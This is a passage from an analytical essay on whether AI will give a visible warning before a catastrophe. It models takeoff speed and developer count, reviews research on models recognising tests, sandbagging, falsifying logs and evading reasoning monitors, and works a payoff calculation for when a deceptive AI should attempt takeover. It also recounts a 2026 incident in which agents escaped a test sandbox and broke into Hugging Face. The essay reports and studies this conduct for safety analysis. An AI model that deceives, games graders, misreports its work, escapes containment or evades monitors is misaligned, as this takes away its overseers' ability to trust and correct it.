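The AI systems did win in one version, in which titotal spread the releases over 50 years and assumed that the first system would need a century to prepare and the last only a year. The early systems made mistakes but still expected to wait many decades, and stronger systems overtook them before they acted. When the first system needed 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again. The AI wins only if its abilities improve quickly compared with the time that early systems plan to wait, and if the early systems'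 errors are small. titotal thought this unlikely, but it shows that a takeoff lasting decades could pass without a failed attempt.

Some of the assumptions favour early failure. An AI that waited until it was 99.999% sure of winning might overestimate its chances and still win. titotal doubted that every AI would be so cautious. An AI that valued victory highly enough, titotal noted, might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, a more extreme gamble than the 1% chance Kokotajlo imagined.

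Developers' own precautions could also remove public warnings. If a company detects and stops most attempts by weak systems, the first attempt that the public sees will come from a system good enough to get past the company. The longer the precautions keep working, the more capable that system will be, which could make its attempt more likely to succeed. The stopped attempts would still serve as warnings to the company, and to others if it published them.

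An attack made years too early may be too weak to frighten anyone. titotal accepted that a laughably weak attack could make people complacent if there were only a few rogue systems, but thought a series of slightly stronger attacks would make the danger obvious.

People who expect less warning think a series of incidents could make the public less alarmed, because people would get used to them. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it won't be news when AI systems try a little harder to escape, and by the time they try more competently it will be an old story. The LessWrong post counts only sudden, unexpected events as warning shots and raises the concern that people get used to gradual change. Its examples include the use of drones to deliver tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused outrage in the region but no lasting response.

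The effect of a slow takeoff is less certain than the window model suggests. More time means more incidents, which raises the chance that at least one is serious, but each incident also makes the next less surprising. Estimates of whether a disaster will happen should therefore rise with a longer window, while estimates of whether one will change people's minds, like Kokotajlo's in 2020, might rise much less.

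### Current evidence on pace

By 2026, evidence about the pace of AI suggested a shorter window than many people had assumed when making the 2020 and 2022 estimates. That autumn, Christiano, who had expected much slower progress, raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds.

The model gives a rough idea of how much a revision like that matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the window is two months if there is a sustained acceleration and two years otherwise. With five developers, raising the chance of acceleration from one half to two thirds lowers the chance of a visible disaster from 51% to 39%. The effect would be smaller if the acceleration were less extreme. The revision is also one person's judgement, not a measurement of the window.

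*AI 2027* treats takeoffs lasting from about ten weeks to five years as plausible, with a central guess of one year. With one developer, the chance of a visible disaster is 4% for a ten-week takeoff, 18% for one year and 63% for five years. Uncertainty about how quickly AI can automate its own research is therefore enough to produce most of the spread between low and high estimates, even without disagreement about misbehaviour.

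The pace of AI progress also affects the share of catastrophes that follow a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. If rapid and slow progress are equally likely, five out of six catastrophes would happen under rapid progress, which leaves the least time for a smaller disaster first.

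With the two-month window for rapid progress and the two-year window for slow progress, a visible disaster happens in 51% of all futures but comes before only about 27% of catastrophes. This assumes that, at a given pace, a disaster doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. Faster progress can therefore lower an estimate like Lifland's, which is roughly a share of catastrophes, more than it lowers an estimate across all futures.

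### Current evidence on the number of developers

Having several developers near the frontier has the opposite effect, making a warning more likely than it would be with a single leader. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, which was meant to be more realistic than the original, has two American rivals a month behind the leader.

How much rivals raise the chance of a visible disaster depends on how far they lag behind the leader. A rival that is a month behind spends a month less in the window, because the window closes when the leader's AI can take over. The *NW* in the formula therefore becomes the total time that all developers spend in the window. With two rivals, each a month behind, a two-year window gives 24 months for the leader and 23 for each rival, or 70 in total. The chance of a visible disaster rises from 33% for the leader alone to 69%. In a two-month window, the total is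 four months, and the chance rises from 3% to 6%.

Takeoff speed and industry concentration therefore reinforce each other. When the window is short, even a small lag is enough for most competitors to miss it, so an industry with many developers can behave as if it had only one. Hubinger makes this kind of claim in expecting the reckless organisations to be too far behind to matter.

The same reasoning applies to open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose ten groups use open models that are six months behind the leader, each with the same rate of 0.2. In a two-year window, they raise the chance of a visible disaster from 33% to 97%. In a two-month window, they add nothing, because their models become dangerous only after the leader's model can take over.

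According to the LessWrong post, open models are still becoming more capable and can't be safeguarded against misuse. The post also cites cyberattacks since 2025 in which AI agents did most of the work, so an attacker now needs less expertise. This raises estimates that count any AI disaster, such as Lifland's, much more than it raises Shah's, which count only disasters caused by systems acting against their designers' wishes.

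There is less evidence about how similar AI systems are. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that agents from one developer can act together, so it would be a mistake to count each copy as an independent source of disasters. The attack doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would cooperate, and Hubinger's argument can count those companies as one only if they would.

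## When deception emerges

The window model does not work for a deceptive system that chooses when to act. The chance of a warning then depends on when the system becomes good at judging whether it will get away with misbehaving.

Deceiving people and judging whether they will find out are separate abilities. An AI that learns to lie long before it learns to judge the risk will lie clumsily, and people will probably catch it. If they have a 20% chance of catching each clumsy lie, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten. If the AI learns to judge the risk after a single lie, the chance is 20%. If it can judge the risk before it has a reason to lie, the chance may be close to zero.

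Even in a slow takeoff, the two abilities could emerge close together because, as Carlsmith suspected, both may depend on the same understanding of people and of the AI's own situation.

### Three assumptions about timing

Shah assumed that AI systems would start deceiving early and get better at it gradually, as people do, so the public would see many systems deceive badly before any did it well.

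Hubinger and Kokotajlo assumed that an AI would develop good judgement along with the ability to deceive, or soon enough to avoid attempting a takeover that would fail. Hubinger also expected developers to catch any AI that deceived clumsily before releasing it.

Christiano, Carlsmith and Karnofsky expected crude failures, which developers would gradually train away until only patient systems remained. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, holds a related view. He told Wiblin that models can scheme but can't yet hide it completely, and that this window is closing.

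The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how companies might bring this about. When a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding the cause. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after it made the news. They contrast this with the investigation of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, in which engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials.

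The window model gives a rough idea of how much the assumption matters. The table uses five developers, a two-year window and a rate of one disaster per developer every five years. It assumes that deceptive systems cause all the disasters and that developers who train away crude failures take six months to do so.

| Assumption | Closest authors | When people catch deceptive systems | Chance of a visible disaster |
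|---|---|---|---|
| Early and gradual | Shah | Throughout the two years | 86% |
| Crude failures, then patience | Christiano, Carlsmith, Karnofsky | First six months only | 39% |
| Late and skilled | Hubinger, Kokotajlo | Never | 0% |

If crude failures stop after six months, any disaster comes at least 18 months before the window closes. That leaves people time to react, but they would also see 18 months of good behaviour and might conclude that they had solved the problem.

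These figures leave out accidents and misuse. Lifland's 75% depends much less on when deception emerges, because a disaster caused by an obedient AI could count towards it.

### What happened while OpenAI trained o3

Researchers already catch models deceiving people in tests. Some of the best evidence on how deception changes during training comes from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Apollo and OpenAI studied a part of its training in which OpenAI rewarded it for solving hard problems, before any safety training. They ran the same tests on versions from different points in that part, giving the model chances to falsify records, lie about finished work or fail on purpose, and read its reasoning.

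Apollo's chief executive reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) that signs of awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a later analysis of the same training, makes some simple explanations for the rise less likely. The training included no tests of this kind, and the model never remarked on being tested during ordinary capability tests. In at least one test, it reasoned increasingly about oversight, although its reasoning did not get longer.

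Apollo and OpenAI also checked whether this awareness affected behaviour. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn said the effect was clear but incomplete, and he didn't fully know why. Still, a model that recognises tests will probably look safer in them than it is.

OpenAI then gave the model safety training. The table compares the last version from the earlier stage with the released version. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when that is not part of the scenario.

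| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |

OpenAI wrote that the model's apparent success on the log test has two possible explanations: the model might have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded. Shah's and Karnofsky's views both allow for a result like this but differ over which explanation is right. In the test of deliberate failure, misbehaviour became six times as common and researchers could still see it, so that result fits neither a successful cure nor successful concealment.

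OpenAI also looked for metagaming outside tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with the company's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. The model did not show in any confirmed case that it knew it was in real use. These rates cover only reasoning that the models wrote down and that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

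An honest model and a model that only wants a good grade behave the same way whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

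A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed would be rewarded.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The invented documents also seem to have made the models think more about honesty in general, which lowered the rate of broken promises. But the versions compared are copies of one model, so the gap between 87% and 9% must come from what each copy learned about the grader.

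A more important limit for the question of warnings is that the study can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second has a reason to wait for years, while the first may cheat right away, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Later models have begun to respond to much smaller hints. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and used only one task for this comparison. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated across most of a larger benchmark, but it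 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method.

OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra has a similar weakness. The company planted a decoy in a set of hacking problems to test whether its models would go after it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol usually went after the decoy, while Astra never did. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, in at least half of its attempts Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, so it probably recognised the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

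Developers also differ greatly in how many crude failures remain in their models. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models may behave better when they recognize a test, which could partly explain the low rates but hardly the high ones. So even if the most careful companies have trained out most crude failures, the public could still see many from other companies' models, which supports Shah's expectation of variety more than Hubinger's of uniformity.

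### Tests that models recognise

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

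The researchers asked models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But the scores are reliable only if the models answered honestly, and a model that wanted to hide its awareness could deliberately score lower. Counting how often models mention a test can underestimate their awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

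Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the testing document released with the model, it reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. It could have made the model behave better or worse in those transcripts.

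Li and colleagues mention that the risk could be greater because a model that believes it is in a simulation may think its actions have no consequences. If it is wrong, it could cause a real disaster without planning to deceive anyone.

The rise hasn't been steady on every measure. Forkast reported that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so the newer model may have been less aware or may have mentioned its awareness less often.

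By December 2026, OpenAI itself was reporting that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

More realistic tests would help, but they are getting harder to build. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming by AI agents, used GPT-4o to invent the result each time an agent used a tool. Hobbhahn said building a test now includes a stage of convincing the model that it isn't being tested.

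### How far to trust written reasoning

Researchers can still catch a deceptive model that behaves perfectly if it writes down its plans. Developers therefore use a second AI to monitor the model's reasoning, but several 2026 system cards describe this monitoring as less dependable than before.

OpenAI concluded in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, and thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

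A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls this pairing of better behaviour and better concealment "exactly the scary combination". Either change would reduce the number of deceptions that testers catch. Testers who catch 20 deceptions may have caught 80% of 25 or 10% of 200. If they later catch only 10, the model may be deceiving people half as often, or they may be catching half as large a share. They can't tell which from the count alone, because they don't know what share they missed.

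In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, a mild and visible form of dishonesty.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Argon is more reassuring. According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model's reasoning is readable by default, and although it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If that holds for later models, a takeover plan that required a lot of thought would be hard to keep out of the written reasoning. Developers might then get a warning even from a patient system, but the public would learn of it only if the developers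 disclosed it.

Training can weaken this safeguard. OpenAI has warned that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to avoid detection. Carlsmith had the same worry about punishing lies.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded from tests of Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and that the model did not always express it. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to real incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation, behaviour that Anthropic had already been testing for.

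### Why a deceptive system might act too soon

An AI that plans to wait until it is strong enough has to last that long, and developers replace their models often. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which peralice tested in November 2026, came about two months after Fable 5.1.

The forum post *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a model with its own goals that has just finished its main training. The model knows that its developers will soon train it further, which may produce a successor with different goals. It also suspects that a rival company is building another model, and knows that one may already exist. If none of these models would share its goals, it gains nothing by waiting, so a takeover attempt that will almost certainly fail may still be its best option.

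*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that developers might abandon a model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a change of chief executive, so even a model they trusted completely would face some pressure to act.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *q* be the chance that the AI would succeed if it lasted until it was strong, *r* the chance that developers replace it first, and *v* the value it places on a future with its successor, where a successful takeover is worth 1. Then:

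Value of waiting = (1 − *r*) × *q* + *r* × *v*

Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of succeeding now and a 90% chance later, and that a failed attempt would alarm people so much that the successor would be worth nothing to it.

| Chance of replacement | Value of the successor | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 45% | Wait |
| 95% | 0 | 4.5% | Act now |
| 95% | 0.1 | 14% | Wait |

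With these invented numbers, the AI acts early only if replacement is almost certain and it barely cares about its successor. The forum post raises much the same objection to its own argument, that a weak AI might prefer to avoid attention if it expected later models to share some of its values, because frightening people could lead them to solve alignment.

The answer therefore depends on how similar an AI's successors are to it, and Hubinger expected them to be very similar. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he added that many organisations would probably copy what others had done even after someone had shown that it was unsafe. An AI might also make its successor more like itself, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. However, the o3 results suggest that a few more months of the same kind of training can change what a model responds to, so a model would have reason to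 fear even its own later versions.

The forum post also mentions that a model whose goals vary between conversations may have only one conversation in which to act. That makes an early attempt more likely, but the attempt would be weak and may not frighten anyone.

The other reason to expect early action is that AI systems' abilities are uneven. A takeover might require hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and a good understanding of how people would respond. A system could be far better than any person at one of these but poor at another, and misjudge its chances because of that weakness.

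Current models make mistakes about the facts that a deceptive system would most need to know. Hobbhahn described a test involving a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model did not accept that such a successor could exist, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario. Other models get the date badly wrong. OpenAI found that a model can correctly recognise a test of its alignment and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards.

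Errors can also make a system too cautious. A model that mistakes real use for a test may behave well when nobody is watching, and so miss a chance to misbehave. Even if a system's abilities develop unevenly, its judgement need not develop last. In o3, the ability to recognise tests grew during training meant to improve other skills, and the newest models in *EvalDetectBench* are the best at it. A system that knew that first movers tend to be overconfident could correct for this, as a careful bidder at an auction bids below their estimate of an item's value.

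These replies apply mainly to takeover attempts, where a system has a lot to lose and so a strong reason to check its judgement. A system may see little risk in trying fraud, sabotage or cheating, so the replies apply much less to those cases. Uneven ability therefore raises the chance of the lesser disasters in Shah's list more than the chance of a failed takeover.

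## How large a disaster must be, and what has happened so far

Estimates differ widely in how serious an event must be to count as a visible disaster. The lowest threshold is met if a company reports that its own model deceived someone, while the highest requires AI to do more than $1 trillion of damage. The table lists these thresholds beside the probabilities people gave them.

| Event | Smallest harm that counts | Probability |
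|---|---|---|
| Shah's minor grade | Some damage, mostly to reputation | 95% |
| Shah's moderate grade | An act comparable to a crime | 90% |
| At least one warning shot (Lifland) | Not stated | 75% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 (McCaslin and colleagues) | None, if the company reports it | Experts 66%, superforecasters 32% |
| Shah's major grade | Lots of damage and huge news | 60% |
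| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 (McCaslin and colleagues) | 1% of a country's people lose access to their money for a year, or a similar restriction | Experts 37%, superforecasters 16% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world (Shah) | Not stated | 20% |
| A sudden, destructive event that people blame on AI (Bensinger) | Roughly 300 deaths | 12% |
| A survivable failure of power-seeking AI by 2070 (Carlsmith) | More than $1 trillion of damage | About 8% to 13.5% (arithmetic) |
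| An AI gambles on conquest and fails (Kokotajlo) | None, but half the sceptics must change their minds | About 5% |
| An AI defeats itself (a respondent to Kokotajlo) | None, but half the sceptics must change their minds | 2–10% |

Shah's four figures reflect one set of beliefs, and they fall from 95% to 20% as the event becomes more serious. That fall covers 75 of the 93 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures in the table. Some of it may be due to the conditions he attached, which also change from grade to grade.

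Forecasts can also differ widely for a single event. Every source defines administrative disempowerment the same way, but the experts gave it 37%, traders on Manifold 34% and the superforecasters 16%. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave it 7.9% in January 2025. The highest figure is only 29 percentage points above the lowest, but it is 4.7 times as large, about the same ratio as between Shah's 95% and his 20%. The severity bar therefore explains much of the spread, but for the less likely events, disagreement about the same event can matter just as much.

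Part of that disagreement may come from what people imagine when they read the definition. In a note to the question, McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. One per cent of the British population is roughly 670,000 people. If an AI system had made those decisions and kept the accounts closed for a year, it might have met the condition, but many people would have seen it as bad customer service rather than a disaster.

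### Comparing deaths with dollars

Several definitions accept either a number of deaths or an amount of damage, including some of the questions that McCaslin and colleagues drafted but left out of their final set. One of these, "Warning shots", requires AI to kill at least 200 people or do at least $2 billion of damage by 2040, and then to do so again at least two years later. Another sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, and a third at 1,000 deaths or $10 billion. All three equate one death with $10 million of damage, as one of the Manifold markets does.

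At that rate, Bensinger's 300 deaths are equivalent to $3 billion, and Carlsmith's $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Carlsmith's threshold is therefore more than 300 times higher than Bensinger's, yet their probabilities are nearly the same, at 12% and 8%. Two people who agreed about AI would not give such similar probabilities for disasters of such different sizes, so they disagree more than the percentages suggest. Carlsmith's estimate also excludes accidents and misuse, which Bensinger's includes, so the disagreement is even larger.

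Other definitions use very different rates.

| Source | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher bar | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower bar | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| MIT's Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

An event has to meet only one of the two conditions, and which one is easier to meet depends on the kind of disaster. For the 2026 panel, a plane crash that killed 60 people would count, but a cyberattack that killed nobody would have to do $100 billion of damage, a hundred times what the lower Metaculus question requires. The damage threshold matters for the events of 2026 because the best-documented incidents were break-ins by software.

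### Bars that depend on the reaction

Kokotajlo's bar depends on whether an event changes people's minds and requires no harm, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of deaths or dollars. Christiano doubted that even COVID-19 would meet the equivalent bar for pandemics. Someone else in the 2020 discussion could think of only one event that might meet the bar for any existential risk, which was people having to divert an asteroid from hitting the Earth. That would kill nobody, and the commenter was not sure that even this would persuade half the sceptics.

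A strong reaction can also come without an accident. In *AI 2040*, the scenario Kokotajlo's team published as a recommendation, AI becomes the main topic of the 2028 American election because people have begun to feel its effects on jobs.

Even very large disasters might not persuade the most confident sceptics. The LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics how they would respond if escalating warning shots killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25%, which would still leave them sceptical. If those answers are typical, an event could do far more harm than anything on Bensinger's scale and still not meet Kokotajlo's threshold.

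### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 for which there are detailed accounts is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Luisa Rodriguez described it two weeks later while interviewing Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. OpenAI was testing its most advanced model, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, on a hacking problem so hard that the people who wrote it weren't sure anyone could solve it. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where, as Rodriguez understood it, they expected to find the answers.

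Later work changed that account slightly. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked, not stealing the answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good score.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Hugging Face could tell it was dealing with an AI partly from the speed of the attack. The company was also puzzled that the intruder went after its cybersecurity data sets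 when it could have tried to steal money.

The harm was the intrusion and whatever it cost to investigate and repair. OpenAI contained the agents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then took a two-week pause from the training that prepares its latest models for release.

OpenAI's agents had also broken loose inside the company in May, and Anthropic's models had acted without authorisation too. In an earlier case that Kokotajlo mentioned, Anthropic told its Mythos model to try to escape from a test environment and contact a researcher, and it did. That showed what the model could do, but unlike the other incidents it was not misbehaviour, because the model was following instructions.

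### Which bars the incidents have reached

The July attack clearly reaches Shah's minor grade, which requires only some damage, bad publicity and lost trust. It also fits Carlsmith's broad definition of a warning shot, because people noticed and stopped an unauthorised attempt to gain access and control.

It probably reaches Shah's moderate grade as well. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime in most countries when a person does it, and Shah required only an act comparable to something the law punishes. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but permission to attack one system would be little defence for a security consultant who broke into another company's as well. Nobody lost money, as they would in Shah's example of embezzlement, but his list also includes an AI that helps minors find shops selling drugs and alcohol, so theft can't be essential.

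In that last example, an AI does what a user asks when its designers wouldn't want it to, which suggests that some misuse belongs in the same grade. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and obtain large amounts of private data. If the agents' developers had trained them to refuse such requests, these break-ins would be a second example. They would also count for Lifland if they frightened enough people, since he set no requirement about the AI's goals.

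No AI incident so far has reached Shah's major grade, which requires lots of damage as well as huge news. The July attack on Hugging Face was certainly news, but it disrupted nothing that large numbers of people depend on. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, caused that kind of disruption. Criminals locked the company's billing systems, the company shut the pipeline, and drivers across the region ran short of petrol. That happened before capable AI agents existed, but if an AI had done it on its own initiative and hidden its plans, there would be a strong case for grading it major.

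A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in the same month as the Hugging Face attack came closer to that kind of harm. But there was no early confirmation that AI had played a part, and a disaster counts as a visible AI disaster only if someone can trace it to AI.

Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion is further away still. If an incident like July's cost $10 million, it would take a hundred thousand of them to reach it. However, Carlsmith chose that threshold, and his argument can be made without it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets his premises beside its own versions, one of which claims only that some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Someone could argue that the agents have already made that claim true, because they took control of computers to get a score in a way they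 weren't supposed to. If the claim must also include the damage, it is almost entirely untested.

The questions in *Conditional Trees* give mixed results. The one about deceptive behaviour has three alternative conditions, and any one of them is enough:

- One of the top three AI companies develops or releases a system that does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or internal inquiry finds that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively. Passive concealment counts.
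- Such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and experts conclude that it was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
- A top AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour or something equivalent.

The third condition can be met without any harm, and it does not exclude tests. OpenAI's report that a version of o3 usually falsified logs under pressure seems to meet it. The agents' hidden message board might also meet the first condition. A strict judge might require a company's own report to use the word "deceptive", but on an ordinary reading this event has already happened, more than three years before the deadline.

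The question about developers trying to disable a power-seeking AI is harder to settle. OpenAI stopped the agents and interrupted its training, which may well have cost more than the required $5 million. But it kept developing similar models, and stopping some copies may not count as disabling the AI. The administrative question is easy to settle, because no incident has stopped a measurable share of any country's people from accessing their money, voting or moving freely.

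The attack also does not count as a failed takeover because, as Christiano noted, the agents did not aim for complete control. Whether it met Kokotajlo's 2020 bar is unknown. Finding out would take a survey of people who had dismissed the risk, and the best-known reactions came from people who were already worried, such as Christiano.

### Whether to call them warning shots

Researchers who agree on the facts of the July attack can still disagree about whether it was a warning shot, because they define the term differently. Hubinger counted only harm from AI that its developers had already released, which excludes the attack because OpenAI was still testing these agents. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a participant, probably Kokotajlo, required a death or the loss of millions of dollars.

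Shah, who wanted only agreement among experts, regarded even a well-known demonstration that hurt nobody as a minor warning shot. In it, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, wrote that he at first found the demonstration annoying because its lesson was so obvious, but he later admitted that it was the most compelling video of the problem he could find.

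The other participant doubted that the boat would wake most people up. Shah agreed that it was weak evidence, because many experts' main objection was that existing methods would never produce AI with human-level general ability, and a boat going in circles doesn't address that. The July attack addresses it a little, since it required skills that few people have, although a sceptic could reply that excellent hacking isn't general ability.

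In his July interview, Kokotajlo treated the attack as a small example of a much larger danger. He agreed with other commentators that no part of it was new. AI systems had already disobeyed instructions, knowingly cheated, covered it up, and hacked into things when people told them to. This time they did all of this in one attack, outside the test and against a company unconnected to it. Rodriguez thought it mattered that people no longer had to imagine the combination.

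That description also gives sceptics their best argument, because if every part of the attack was familiar, someone who dismissed the parts may see no reason to be alarmed by the whole. The agents' goal was also small. Kokotajlo himself thought they were probably obsessed with a good score on a task that lasted a day or less. He expected later systems to have goals such as a company's annual profits or victory in a war, and to fail in similarly ambitious ways. The attack provides no direct evidence for this prediction about how training will change AI systems' goals. The disagreement fits Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation.

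People's conclusions also depend on whether they think engineers can fix such faults as they appear. Rodriguez asked why OpenAI couldn't learn from July and carry on like that. 80,000 Hours records Kokotajlo's answer that some failures stay hidden until it is too late, so no incident would prompt the repair. Carlsmith had made a similar point about children. Adults easily spot their lies, but that doesn't teach a parent to catch a much cleverer liar.

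Even people who accept the warning may carry on. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. People might know that the chimpanzees would seize power if they could, and still find them too useful to leave in the laboratory. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack, which is roughly what Carlsmith expected of a developer with a useful product and strong competitors. The company had not necessarily ignored the attack, since it had paused some training and Astra broke security restrictions less often than the model before it. Carlsmith allowed that such competition need not be ruinous, and pointed out that drug companies also compete to be first without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

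Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. On that timeline, there would be only about two and a half years after the attack for a more persuasive event to happen first.

### From a lower bar to a higher one

Meeting a low bar says surprisingly little about a high one, especially for a forecaster who expected the low one to be met. Suppose a major incident can happen only in futures that also have a moderate one. Then:

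P(major | moderate) = P(major) ÷ P(moderate)

Using Shah's figures, and ignoring the different conditions he attached to each, this is 60% ÷ 90%, or about 67%. Dividing his 20% for a failed takeover by the same 90% gives about 22%. The July attack should barely change either estimate, because he was already almost certain that something like it would happen.

Someone who had given a moderate incident a 30% chance and a major one 12% would now have to raise the major one to 40%. The attack is therefore a much bigger surprise for someone who thought AI would never commit anything like a crime. It also favours Shah's 90% forecast of a moderate incident over the 30% forecast by three to one. This is useful but limited support, since it comes from a single event, and it extends to his forecasts of more severe incidents only to the extent that he reached them by the same reasoning.

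The same effect appears in actual forecasts on the deceptive-behaviour question. The experts gave that event a 66% chance and thought it would make extinction 1.1 times as likely, so if it has now happened, their 17% estimate of extinction risk rises to about 19%. The superforecasters gave it a 32% chance and thought it would make extinction 3.2 times as likely, which would raise their average estimate from 0.25% to about 0.8%. That group had only eight people, so one or two strong opinions could account for most of the change.
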